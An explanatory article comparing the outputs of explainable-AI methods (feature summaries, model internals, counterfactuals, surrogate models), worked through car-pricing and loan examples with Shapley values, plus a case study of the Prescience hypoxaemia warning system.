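# Types of explanation output: feature summaries, model internals, data points and surrogate models compared

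## What an explanation method returns

An explanation method takes a machine-learning model and produces information that helps people understand what the model does. Many modern models make predictions using millions or billions of numbers, too many for anyone to follow by hand. The research field that addresses this problem is called explainable artificial intelligence, or interpretable machine learning. Depending on the method, the output may be a score for every input, a curve, a few examples, or a second, simpler model.

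The pricing of second-hand cars is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A model, in this setting, is a rule that turns facts about a car into an estimated price. The facts are the features, here age in years and kilometres driven, and the estimate is the prediction. A computer fits the rule to training data, which in this case would be records of past sales. The statistician Christoph Molnar, in *Terminology*, defines the target as the information that the machine learns to predict; here it is the price. Fitting settles the parameters, the numbers inside the rule. A very simple model might come out as

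predicted price = 18,000 − 1,200 × age − 0.05 × kilometres

with all amounts in euros. For a five-year-old car with 60,000 kilometres it gives 18,000 − 6,000 − 3,000 = 9,000. This is a transparent model, because a person can read its three parameters directly. A dealer in search of better estimates might instead average the answers of five hundred decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the car. The result is a black box, a model too complex to read. The same term covers models whose owners keep the parameters secret.

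In everyday speech, "explanation" can mean either a procedure or its product. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, separates the two. If an algorithm colours in the parts of a photograph that mattered to a classification, the algorithm is the process of explaining and the coloured map is its output. The distinction matters because one technique can produce several kinds of output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this for attribution scores, which credit a share of one prediction to something that contributed to it. Removing part of the input and measuring how the prediction changes gives a score for a feature. Removing an example from the training data and retraining gives a score for that example, and disturbing a component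 inside the network gives a score for that component. The technique is much the same in each case, but the user learns about the input, the training data or the network's internals.

### Molnar's classification by result

An earlier edition of Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* sorts interpretability methods by what they return and lists five types of result (in the section *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*).

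A feature summary statistic is a number for each feature, or for each pair of features when it measures their interaction. Permutation feature importance is a common example. To compute it for kilometres driven, an analyst shuffles the kilometre readings among the cars in a data set and measures how much the model's average error grows. If the error rises from 600 to 1,500 euros, the importance of kilometres is 900 euros. A feature summary visualization shows the same sort of information in a picture. To draw a partial dependence curve for age, an analyst sets the age of every car in the data to one year and averages the predictions, repeats this for each other age, and plots the averages. Molnar notes that some summaries make sense only as drawings, since few people can read a curve from a list of coordinates.

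Model internals are the model's own parameters or structure. For the pricing formula, they are the three numbers; for a decision tree, they are the features and thresholds used for its splits. Molnar also counts pictures of a neural network's learned features as model internals. A learned feature is a pattern inside the network that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as a texture. The word "feature" on its own always means an input variable.

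Some methods return data points, either existing or new. A prototype is an existing data point that represents a group, such as a car that typifies the cheap end of the market. A counterfactual is a changed version of an input, as close to the original as possible, that gets a different prediction. If the owner of the 9,000-euro car had hoped for 10,000, the same car with 40,000 kilometres would be a counterfactual.

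The remaining type of result is an interpretable model that approximates a black box, usually called a surrogate model. The dealer could fit one small tree to the five hundred trees' estimates, rather than to the actual sale prices, and then read the small tree. A surrogate can approximate the black box everywhere or only near one input.

Molnar's two sorts of feature summary differ more in presentation than in content. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) generalize this in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, treating what an explanation conveys as mostly independent of how it is presented. Numbers and curves can therefore both count as feature summaries, which leaves four kinds of output: feature summaries, model internals, data-point explanations and surrogate models.

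One of Molnar's two cautions about his list is that a model internal can also be a feature summary. The −1,200 in the pricing formula is both a model parameter and a complete summary of how age affects the predicted price. A linear model's weights therefore belong in both categories, but a single weight from a large neural network is only an internal, because it doesn't summarise anything a person would recognise.

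He also cautions that data points help only if people can read them, which works well for images and texts but less well for tables with hundreds of columns. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of counterfactuals for all three types of data. One turns a handwritten 3 into an 8. Another deletes "not" from the sentence "The movie is not that bad", which flips the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. A reader can take in both at a glance. The table example changes a person's level of education and with it the predicted income bracket. It is just as clear, but only because so few columns are shown. With three hundred columns, the reader would need a list of the ones that had changed, which would resemble a feature summary.

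Bodria and colleagues' scheme includes prototypes and counterfactuals for tables, images and text. Other outputs depend on the data type, with rules and importance scores for tables, maps of relevant pixels for images, and highlighted words for text.

### Scope, timing and access

Explanation methods also differ in three ways besides the kind of output they return. They can explain a single prediction, such as the price of one car (a local explanation), or the model's behaviour as a whole (a global explanation). Interpretability can be built in, when the developer restricts the model to a readable form from the start, or post hoc, when someone applies a method after training. Model-specific methods work on one type of model, while model-agnostic methods work on any model because they need only its inputs and predictions.

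The answers depend partly on the output. Any method that returns internals is model-specific by definition, because a tree has splits and a linear formula does not. Scope can vary even within one kind of output. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) gives the example of a decision tree that is too large for anyone to grasp as a whole, although a person can still trace the path that led to one decision. The same internals therefore work as a local explanation but not as a global one.

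### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the behaviour of the model it explains. Bodria and colleagues describe a direct way to measure it for surrogate models, which is to give the surrogate and the black box the same inputs and compare their predictions. If the dealer's small tree and the five hundred trees place 920 out of 1,000 cars in the same price band, fidelity is 92 per cent. The calculation doesn't use the actual sale prices, so a surrogate can have high fidelity to a bad model and reproduce its mistakes.

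Researchers test a feature summary indirectly because it makes no predictions of its own. They remove the highest-ranked features and see whether the model's output changes as much as the ranking implies. A counterfactual is easier to check in one respect, since anyone with access to the model can feed in the altered input and see whether the prediction changes.

The literature uses the word in a weaker and a stronger sense. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) uses it for agreement between outputs. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses it to mean that the explanation captures the model's true decision-making process, and Dembinsky and colleagues define it in nearly the same way. An explanation can meet the weaker definition without meeting the stronger one. Old cars have usually been driven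 further than new ones, so a surrogate that uses only age might match a black box that uses only kilometres on almost every car in the data. The surrogate would still be wrong about the reasons for the predictions, and the two models would disagree on an old car with hardly any kilometres. Nauta and colleagues note that developers train global surrogates to give the same predictions as the black box without regard to its internal reasoning. A high agreement score is therefore good evidence that the surrogate will match the black box's predictions on similar data, but rather poor evidence that it reaches them in the same way.

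Fidelity also differs from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation looks sensible to a person. Suppose a map of relevant pixels highlights the background of a photograph and not the animal in it. The method may have failed, or the model may in fact rely on the background, and inspecting the map cannot settle which. A sensible-looking map can also mislead. Nauta and colleagues cite experiments in which such maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using the model at all. Even so, a third of the method papers they surveyed offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked convincing. About 58 per cent included some quantitative evaluation, and 22 per cent included a study with users.

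### Other ways of grouping the outputs

The survey by Nauta and colleagues is the largest count of what explanation methods return. They searched the titles of papers from twelve major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 that introduced an explanation method. They sorted the methods' outputs into 14 formats, of which feature importance was the most common. Most of the methods explained single predictions.

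The 14 formats are narrower than the categories in Molnar's list. Importance scores, heatmaps, feature plots and yes-or-no highlighting of words or image regions are separate formats, although all of them are feature summaries. Nauta and colleagues separated them partly because they expected different formats to need different tests. Text is also a format, and Dembinsky and colleagues likewise give written explanations their own category. Counterfactuals are not a separate format, because Nauta and colleagues hold that a counterfactual answers a different type of question but is still presented in one of the existing formats, for example as an altered image or a rule.

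In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) take a different approach for IBM's software toolkit AI Explainability 360, starting from the people who need an explanation. A doctor may want to see similar patients with the same diagnosis, while a regulator wants to understand the system as a whole. The researchers arrange methods as a tree of questions. The branches for explaining an already trained model include features, samples and surrogates. They put counterfactuals under features, on the ground that a person who asks what to change wants an answer in terms of their own profile. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is also under features. It fits a small linear model to a black box's behaviour near one input and reports the weights.

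| Method | Molnar's list by result | Arya and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Data point | Features | No format of its own | Examples |
| LIME | Approximating model | Features | Feature importance; localization for image patches | Both surrogate and feature attribution |
| Small decision tree trained on the data | Model internals | Directly interpretable model | Decision tree | Outside the scheme, which covers black boxes only |

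Such disagreements are common. Speith compared eleven papers that contain or discuss such taxonomies and found LIME classified variously as a surrogate model, as explanation by simplification and as feature importance. Speith proposes allowing a method to have more than one result, since LIME both builds a surrogate and produces importance scores. Speith still thinks that sorting by result suits people who must choose a method for an application, because they usually know what kind of explanation their users need. Speith judges that examples and importance scores are often quick to understand without training in machine learning, while surrogate models suit readers with a solid background in it.

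Subhash and colleagues propose a coarser split into function-based, feature-attribution and example-based explanations. A function-based explanation is anything that yields its own prediction when given an input, so the category includes both transparent models and surrogates. Grouping them is reasonable because a small tree looks the same on paper whether it is the model or an imitation of one. Separating internals from surrogates, however, makes it clearer that a surrogate can misrepresent the model. A tree that is itself the model has perfect fidelity, and the only doubt is whether a person can follow it. If the tree instead imitates five hundred others, a reader may follow every branch and still be misled about the model that sets the price.

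Molnar has since shifted his emphasis. In the third edition of his book, which he announced in March 2025, the chapter *Methods Overview* sorts methods by whether their interpretability is built in or post hoc, whether they are model-agnostic or model-specific, and whether they are local or global. The chapter closes with a passage headed "The lines are blurred", and one of its examples can be applied to the pricing formula. Multiplying each feature of the 9,000-euro car by its weight gives contributions of −6,000 euros for age and −3,000 for kilometres. If the average car in the data is eight years old and has 100,000 kilometres, the average contributions are −9,600 and −5,000. The car's age therefore contributes 3,600 euros more than average and its kilometres 2,000 more, which together account for the whole gap between the average prediction of 3,400 and this car's 9,000. These differences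 are Shapley values, a form of attribution score that analysts usually compute for black boxes without looking inside them, but here they come directly from the model's parameters.

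## One loan refusal explained in four ways

The kinds of output are easiest to compare on a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants on three yes-or-no features: a steady job, savings, and a clean credit history, meaning no missed payments. Each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the invented model is

score = 20 + 10 × job + 10 × savings + 40 × job × history

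The lender grants a loan at 50 points or more. The last term is an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on another. A clean history adds 40 points for applicants with a job and nothing for anyone else. The three features have eight possible combinations, which are equally common in the lender's data.

| Job | Savings | Clean history | Score | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 20 | no |
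| no | no | yes | 20 | no |
| no | yes | no | 30 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 30 | no |
| yes | no | no | 30 | no |
| yes | no | yes | 70 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 40 | no |
| yes | yes | yes | 80 | yes |

The average score is 40. Applicant A has a job but neither savings nor a clean history, and scores 30. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan.

### Feature summaries: Shapley values and partial dependence

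A's score is 10 points below the average. The Shapley value divides this gap among the features. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the payout of a cooperative game among its players. In machine learning, the features are the players and the payout is the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, according to the chapter *Shapley Values* in Molnar's textbook.

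An analyst could learn A's features one at a time and, after each one, average the scores of the applicants who still match. Before the analyst knows any features, the average is 40. Applicants with a job average 55, so the job contributes +15. Those with a job and no savings average 50, so the lack of savings contributes −5. Adding the bad history leaves only A's own score of 30, so the history contributes −20. A different order gives different contributions, because a job raises the average less when the analyst already knows that the history is bad. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders.

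| Order in which the features become known | Job | Savings | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| job, savings, history | +15 | −5 | −20 |
| job, history, savings | +15 | −5 | −20 |
| savings, job, history | +15 | −5 | −20 |
| savings, history, job | +5 | −5 | −10 |
| history, job, savings | +5 | −5 | −10 |
| history, savings, job | +5 | −5 | −10 |
| **Shapley value** | **+10** | **−5** | **−15** |

The general formula for the Shapley value of a feature j is

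φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, including the empty set. Here p is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. With three features, it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. For A's job, this gives 15/3 + 15/6 + 5/6 + 5/3 = 10. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so for real models analysts usually estimate the values from a sample.

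The three values add up to −10, the gap between A's score and the average. The Shapley value is the only attribution method that has this property and three others: features with equal contributions in every set get equal values, a feature that never changes the prediction gets zero, and the values for the sum of two models are the sums of the values for each.

Savings contribute −5 in every order because they don't interact with the other features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the widely used method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and showed that the shortcut from the car example, weight × (value − mean), holds for linear models with independent features. Half of all applicants have savings, so for A the result is 10 × (0 − 0.5) = −5.

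Job and history need the longer calculation. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves that Shapley values split every interaction evenly among the features involved. Taken separately, A's job raises the average by 15 and the lack of a clean history lowers it by 10, which would suggest an average of 45 for applicants with both characteristics. Their actual average is 35. The 10-point difference is due to the interaction, so 5 points are subtracted from each feature's value, and job gets 15 − 5 = 10 and history gets −10 − 5 = −15.

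Bordt and von Luxburg point out that after the split, the values alone don't show whether the model has an interaction. Suppose a second lender uses the formula 10 + 20 × job + 10 × savings + 30 × history. Its average score is also 40, its score for A is also 30, and A's Shapley values are again +10, −5 and −15. But at this lender a clean history helps every applicant, with or without a job.

A clean history would raise A's score by 40 points, or by 30 at the second lender, although the value for history is −15. *Shapley Values* warns that such a value is an average contribution relative to a reference data set, not the effect of a change. The values also depend on which reference data the analyst chooses. If the analyst compares A only with the two kinds of applicant who get loans, whose average score is 75, the values become 0 for job, −5 for savings and −40 for history. The job no longer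 counts in A's favour because everyone in the comparison has one.

To compute v(S), an analyst can average the scores of the applicants who share A's known values, as above, or put A's known values into every record and average the resulting scores. The two methods agree here because all combinations are equally common. If most people with jobs also had savings, the methods could give different Shapley values for the same applicant and model.

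Partial dependence, the other feature summary, describes the model as a whole. The chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* gives the estimate for a feature j at a value x as

PD(x) = (1/n) × Σ f(x, the other features of record i)

where f is the model and the sum runs over all n records. For a yes-or-no feature, the analyst needs only two averages. With history set to "no" for all eight applicants, the scores average 30, and with history set to "yes" they average 50. A clean history therefore seems to be worth 20 points, but no applicant would gain 20 points from one. The four without a job would gain nothing, and the four with a job would gain 40. Separate lines for the individual applicants would reveal the two groups. In a less favourable case, opposite effects can cancel out and leave a flat curve for a feature that matters to everyone.

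### Model internals: the formula itself

If the lender publishes the formula, A needs no other method to understand the score. Lundberg and Lee write, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." The formula shows that savings always add 10 points and that the 40 points require both a job and a clean history. It is exact for all eight applicants, while the Shapley values describe only A and the partial dependence only an average.

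The reader still has to deduce the decision rule from the formula and the threshold of 50, which takes a minute with three features. The score can't exceed 40 without the interaction term and is at least 70 with it. The model therefore approves a loan exactly when the applicant has both a job and a clean history, and savings never change the outcome.

### Data points: the nearest successful applicant

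A data-point explanation would show A the most similar applicant who got the loan. That applicant also has a job and no savings, differs only in having a clean history, and scores 70. Changing either of the other features alone would not get A the loan, since adding savings would bring A's score to 40 and losing the job would lower it to 20.

*Methods Overview* distinguishes counterfactuals, which reflect the model's raw predictions, from attribution methods, which are themselves a kind of model on top of the one they explain. The counterfactual is also much less complete than the Shapley values. It doesn't show that A's job is necessary, because A already has one, and it omits the effect of savings on the score.

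The analyst can look for the successful applicant in the lender's records or construct one by changing A's features. Both methods give the same result here because every combination of features occurs in the data. If the lender had never seen an applicant with a job, a clean history and no savings, the nearest successful applicant on record would have a job, a clean history and savings, and A might conclude that savings were necessary. A constructed example would still show that a clean history is enough, but it would describe a kind of applicant the lender had never dealt with.

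Such gaps are normal in real data. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, found that many commonly used data sets contain few good counterfactuals. According to their figures, cited in *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021), in 95 per cent of the data sets fewer than 1 per cent of the existing counterfactuals differed from the original case in two features or fewer. Most methods therefore construct new examples. Some use existing records to do so, such as NICE (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations), described in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026). NICE finds the nearest existing record with a different prediction and copies its values into the original case until the model's prediction changes. In the case with the missing applicant, copying the clean history first would be enough, without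 changing A's lack of savings.

### Surrogate models: a straight-line formula and a small tree

Now suppose that the lender keeps the formula secret and an analyst has only the eight scores. The analyst fits a linear formula by least squares, which means choosing the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The result is

surrogate score = 10 + 30 × job + 10 × savings + 20 × history

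The weight of 20 for history equals the rise in its partial dependence from 30 to 50. The weights for the other two features also match the changes in their partial dependence, because all combinations are equally common. The surrogate thus combines three average effects in one formula, with no term for the interaction.

A common measure of a surrogate's fidelity is R² (R-squared), the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces:

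R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between surrogate and model) / (sum of squared differences between the model's predictions and their average)

An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than predicting the average every time. The linear surrogate is wrong by 10 points for each of the eight applicants, so its mean squared error is 100. The variance of the model's scores is 450, so R² is 1 − 100/450, or about 0.78.

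The linear surrogate does well by the measure used for the car dealer's small tree, the share of matching decisions. It matches the model on seven of eight decisions. The only mismatch is for the applicant with a job and savings but no clean history, who gets 50 points from the surrogate and 40 from the model.

That mistake matters a great deal to A. The surrogate score for A is 40, and savings would raise it to 50, just enough for a loan. A could save for a year, reapply, and be refused again with 40 points. A could not learn this from the R² or the seven correct decisions, because both measures cover all applicants together.

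A surrogate fitted only to cases near A, which is the idea behind LIME, would avoid the mistake. The formula 20 + 10 × job + 10 × savings + 40 × history matches the model exactly for A and the three applicants who differ from A in one feature. It fails further away. For example, it gives 60 points to an applicant with a clean history and nothing else, while the model gives 20.

A small decision tree also works better than the global linear formula. It splits applicants by whether they have a job, then splits those who do by whether their history is clean. It predicts a loan only for applicants with both. The tree gets all eight decisions right, but it cannot reproduce the scores because it doesn't use savings. If each branch returns the average score of its applicants, the possible outputs are 25, 35 and 75, each 5 points away from the true scores. This tree is the better surrogate for someone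 who wants to know how to get a loan, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether savings affect the score.

### A second applicant

Applicant B has no job, savings or clean history, and scores 20. B's Shapley values are −10 for job, −5 for savings and −5 for history. Savings and history have equal values, even though savings cannot help B get a loan and a clean history is essential. To get the loan, B needs both a job and a clean history, which would raise the score to 70.

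The outputs give B different answers because they answer different questions.

| Output | Question it answers | Answer for B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | How does each feature move this score away from the average? | Job −10, savings −5, history −5 |
| Partial dependence of history | How does the average score change with this feature? | From 30 to 50, as for every applicant |
| Formula | How does the model compute a score? | 20, with nothing added |
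| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that leads to a loan? | A job and a clean history |
| Linear surrogate | Which linear formula comes closest to all the scores? | 10 points; a job plus either savings or a clean history would reach 50 |
| Tree | Which few questions reproduce the decisions? | Refusal at the first question, for lack of a job |

The difficulty arises partly because B's Shapley values explain the score, while B is asking about the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) shows with small models of this sort that a feature can have a large value for a score and no influence on the decision. One remedy is to apply the Shapley formula to the decision, counted as 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. A quarter of all applicants get loans, so B's 0 is 0.25 below the average. Job and history each get −0.125 and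 savings get zero, which fits the facts much better.

The remedy doesn't always work. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) constructs a model with two yes-or-no features that always predicts 1 when the first feature is "yes". When both features are "yes", the first alone guarantees the prediction, but its Shapley value is 0 and the second's is 0.25. The zero is correct as an average, because learning the first feature raises the expected prediction by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second. It misleads only readers who want to know which feature settles the prediction.

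Létoffé and colleagues want attribution scores to answer that question, so they replace v(S) in the formula. Their version is 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are, and 0 otherwise. For B's refusal, job and history get 0.5 each and savings get 0. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on eleven data sets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small data set about iris flowers to roughly zero on images of handwritten digits. The choice of definition can therefore change which features appear most important, though low overlap alone doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

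Even the revised scores don't show whether B needs both a job and a clean history or only one of them. A lender that required either one, rather than both, would also refuse B, and the revised scores would again be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A counterfactual distinguishes the two cases because it specifies a whole set of changes. Fernández-Loría and colleagues require that changing the whole set reverses the decision and that changing only part of it does not. B would therefore get one explanation with two features from the lender that requires both, and two explanations with one feature each from the lender that requires either.

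They found the same pattern with real data from the lending platform Lending Club. They took 71,938 loans, trained a model on 70 per cent of them to predict the probability of default from twelve features, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted probability is above 23 per cent. For one refused applicant, they let only the loan amount and annual income change. Replacing either with its average value reversed the decision, and SHAP gave each feature 0.5. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, reversing the decision required replacing both, and SHAP still gave each feature 0.5.

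## Feature summaries: warning of low oxygen during surgery

Prescience, a system that warns anaesthetists when a patient's blood oxygen is likely to fall, has thousands of features, whereas the loan model had three and a formula short enough to print. Its users may have only a few minutes to act. It shows them a feature summary, which gives the predicted risk and a number for each of the measurements that contributed most to it. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) described the system in a preprint, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in 2018.

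Low blood oxygen, or hypoxaemia, can lead to infections, abnormal heart rhythms and cardiac arrest. Anaesthetists monitor oxygen saturation continuously with a pulse oximeter, but the reading drops only once the problem has started. Lundberg and colleagues set out to predict readings of 92 per cent or lower, using records from 53,126 operations at two hospitals.

They trained two models. One used 3,797 features available before the operation, such as age, weight and diagnosis, to predict whether hypoxaemia would occur at any point during surgery. The other used 3,905 features, including monitor readings, to predict hypoxaemia in the next five minutes. They trained it on about eight million moments from past operations. Both were gradient boosting models, which add up the outputs of many decision trees (4,000 in the first model and 1,242 in the second), each fitted to the errors left by the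 earlier trees. Boosting was far more accurate than a linear model for the five-minute predictions but only slightly more accurate for those made before surgery, so the case for using a black box was much stronger during the operation.

The display gave the risk as a multiple of the typical odds. In one example, the odds were 2.4 times the typical level. A high body mass index multiplied them by 1.9, a low tidal volume (the amount of air exhaled per breath) by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2. Purple marked the factors that raised the risk and green those that lowered it. These multipliers are Shapley values in a different form. Lundberg and colleagues calculated the Shapley values for the logarithm of the odds, where contributions add up, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

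### The test with anaesthetists

Five anaesthetists looked at recordings of past operations and estimated the risk in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each had help from Prescience for about half the cases. Two groups of doctors had this help on opposite halves, so nobody judged the same case twice.

Accuracy was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a doctor rates a random case that led to hypoxaemia as riskier than a random case that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

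| Prediction | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The test did not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, because the doctors always saw both together. Doing so would have required a group that saw only the predicted risk. The risk alone could account for the whole improvement, since a doctor who copied it and ignored the reasons would have done better than the assisted doctors did on average. Lundberg and colleagues note that doctors who departed from the system's estimate were more likely to be wrong than right. The reasons may still help a doctor choose a treatment, but the test did not measure that.

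Lundberg and colleagues estimated that Prescience could help doctors anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States. They assumed that doctors now anticipate 15 per cent of episodes, and they extrapolated from five people working with recordings. The University of Washington (2018), where the team worked, said in its announcement that the researchers had deliberately chosen hard cases for the test during surgery and that Prescience was not quite ready for operating rooms.

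A larger trial with a similar display found no clear benefit. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for clinicians to review patients remotely during surgery and predict death and kidney injury. A random half of the reviews came with a predicted probability and a list of the main features with their Shapley values. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports the results for 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians. The AUC for deaths was 0.793 with help and 0.780 without. For kidney injury it was 0.734 with help and 0.688 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The display did influence clinicians, who agreed more with the models when they had help.

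The trial studied different complications, so it doesn't directly contradict the Prescience result. It also showed predictions and explanations together in one display. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) write in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that no prospective trial has compared how AI with and without explanations affects outcomes around surgery.

### Estimating Shapley values for thousands of features

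The exact calculation needs the model's average prediction for every set of features. Lundberg and colleagues first reduced the number of features by grouping all those from one monitor reading, such as its recent averages over different periods, into a single unit. That still left 45 changing measurements and more than 20 fixed attributes, and even 65 units can form about 37 billion billion sets.

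They therefore used only the sets with the largest weights in the Shapley formula, which are the very small and very large sets. With 65 units, the empty set has a weight of 1/65, while a set of 32 units has a weight below 10⁻²⁰. The procedure adds sets until the estimate is stable enough.

For each set, the procedure puts the patient's known values into reference patients' records and averages the model's predictions, as in the loan example. To save time, Lundberg and colleagues replaced the full data with 20 typical records, each weighted in the average. Their server could then explain a prediction in under five seconds.

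Another approach is to sample the orders in which the features become known. For applicant A in the loan example, the job contributed +15 in three of the six orders and +5 in the other three. A sample of four orders might contain three with +15 and one with +5, which gives an estimate of 12.5 instead of the true 10. Larger samples tend to give more accurate estimates.

TreeSHAP, a method for models made of trees, avoids sampling sets of features. It follows the patient's record down each tree, taking the patient's branch when a split uses a known feature. If the feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. The outcome at the end of a path depends only on the features along that path. The trees in the five-minute model are at most six splits deep, so each path involves at most six features, or 64 sets. The algorithm handles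 these sets together and adds up the results for all the trees. The resulting values are exact for this way of treating missing features, but a different treatment can change them.

### Reference data and correlated features

As with the loan applicants, the explanation depends on the reference data. A body mass index of 34 raises the predicted risk relative to the average surgical patient, but might lower it relative to patients having weight-loss surgery.

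The loan example mentioned two ways to fill in missing features, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls marginal and conditional. The marginal method puts the known values into every reference record, while the conditional method uses only records that already match them. The two give the same results when all the features are independent, but measurements in an operating theatre are often closely related. Some are near duplicates, such as the heart rate from the electrocardiogram (ECG) and the pulse rate from the oximeter in the data for Prescience.

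Suppose these two readings always agree and half of all patients have a fast rate. Two invented models give a risk score for each combination:

| Pulse rate | ECG heart rate | Occurs in patients? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | yes | 10 | 10 |
| fast | fast | yes | 30 | 30 |
| fast | normal | no | 30 | 30 |
| normal | fast | no | 10 | 50 |

Model 1 uses only the pulse rate. Model 2 gives every real patient the same score as Model 1 and differs only for a combination that never occurs. The average score is 20 and a patient with a fast rate scores 30, so that patient's Shapley values must add up to 10.

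| Method | Pulse rate | ECG heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, model 1 | +10 | 0 |
| Marginal, model 2 | 0 | +10 |
| Conditional, either model | +5 | +5 |

The marginal method correctly gives the ECG no credit in model 1, which doesn't use it. For model 2, it shifts all the credit to the ECG because the model gives an impossible patient a score of 50. The conditional method never uses impossible patients, but it gives the ECG half the credit in model 1. That is reasonable for showing what each reading reveals about the score, but misleading as an explanation of what the model computes.

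Correlated features also make rankings unstable when developers retrain a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model in which either income or the ratio of debt to income may rank as the most important feature, depending on the random seed, even with the same data. In gradient boosting, whichever feature the first tree chooses captures much of the information the two share, which leaves less for the other. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public data sets and consider this a conservative figure.

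They also proved that no ranking of correlated features can reflect each model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and rank every pair without ties all at once. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces one that relies more on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other. A stable ranking must give the same order for both, so a ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it ties the two features.

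Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging feature scores across at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between features that the data can't separate. That works well for someone who wants to know which features generally matter for the task. It is less useful to a refused applicant, because the lender used one model and the average may not describe it.

Feature rankings can differ between models even when the features are uncorrelated. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from a linear formula with four independent features and trained several kinds of model, all with low error. Missed payments and credit utilization, whose true importance was 24 and 25, switched ranks between models. But every model ranked recent credit inquiries first and length of credit history second, as in the true formula. The rankings were therefore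 reliable only where the differences in importance were larger.

### Permutation importance and accumulated local effects

Each importance score in Li's example is the average of a feature's absolute Shapley values, which combines many local explanations into one global summary. Permutation importance instead measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. It is the rise in the model's error after an analyst shuffles that feature's values. The analyst uses records left out of training, and averaging over several shuffles makes the result more reliable.

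Suppose the scores from Model 1 in the heart-rate example match the patients' true risks exactly, so its error is zero. Shuffling the pulse rates gives about half the patients the wrong reading, and each wrong reading changes the score by 20 points. The average error rises to 10 points, which is the importance of the pulse rate. Shuffling the ECG readings leaves the error at zero, so their importance is zero.

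A third model might start at 10 points and add 10 for each of the two heart-rate readings that is fast. It would give every real patient the same score as model 1, but shuffling either reading alone would raise the average error by only 5. If the model used more duplicate readings, each could look unimportant even though the model depends heavily on heart rate. An analyst can avoid this by shuffling the related features together, so that each patient receives both readings from the same other patient. The importance of the pair is then 10.

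Global summaries can reveal facts about the data that a single explanation would miss. Lundberg and colleagues found that the patient's hospital was one of the main features in predictions made before surgery. One of the two hospitals was a major trauma centre, whose patients were more prone to hypoxaemia. The hospital hardly mattered to predictions made during surgery, presumably because the monitor readings already captured the difference.

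In their partial dependence curves, the predicted risk rose steadily above a body mass index of 26 and more than doubled by 50. Such curves have the same problem with correlated features as the marginal method. To calculate the curve for tidal volume, an analyst gives every patient the same volume, including a small child and a very large adult.

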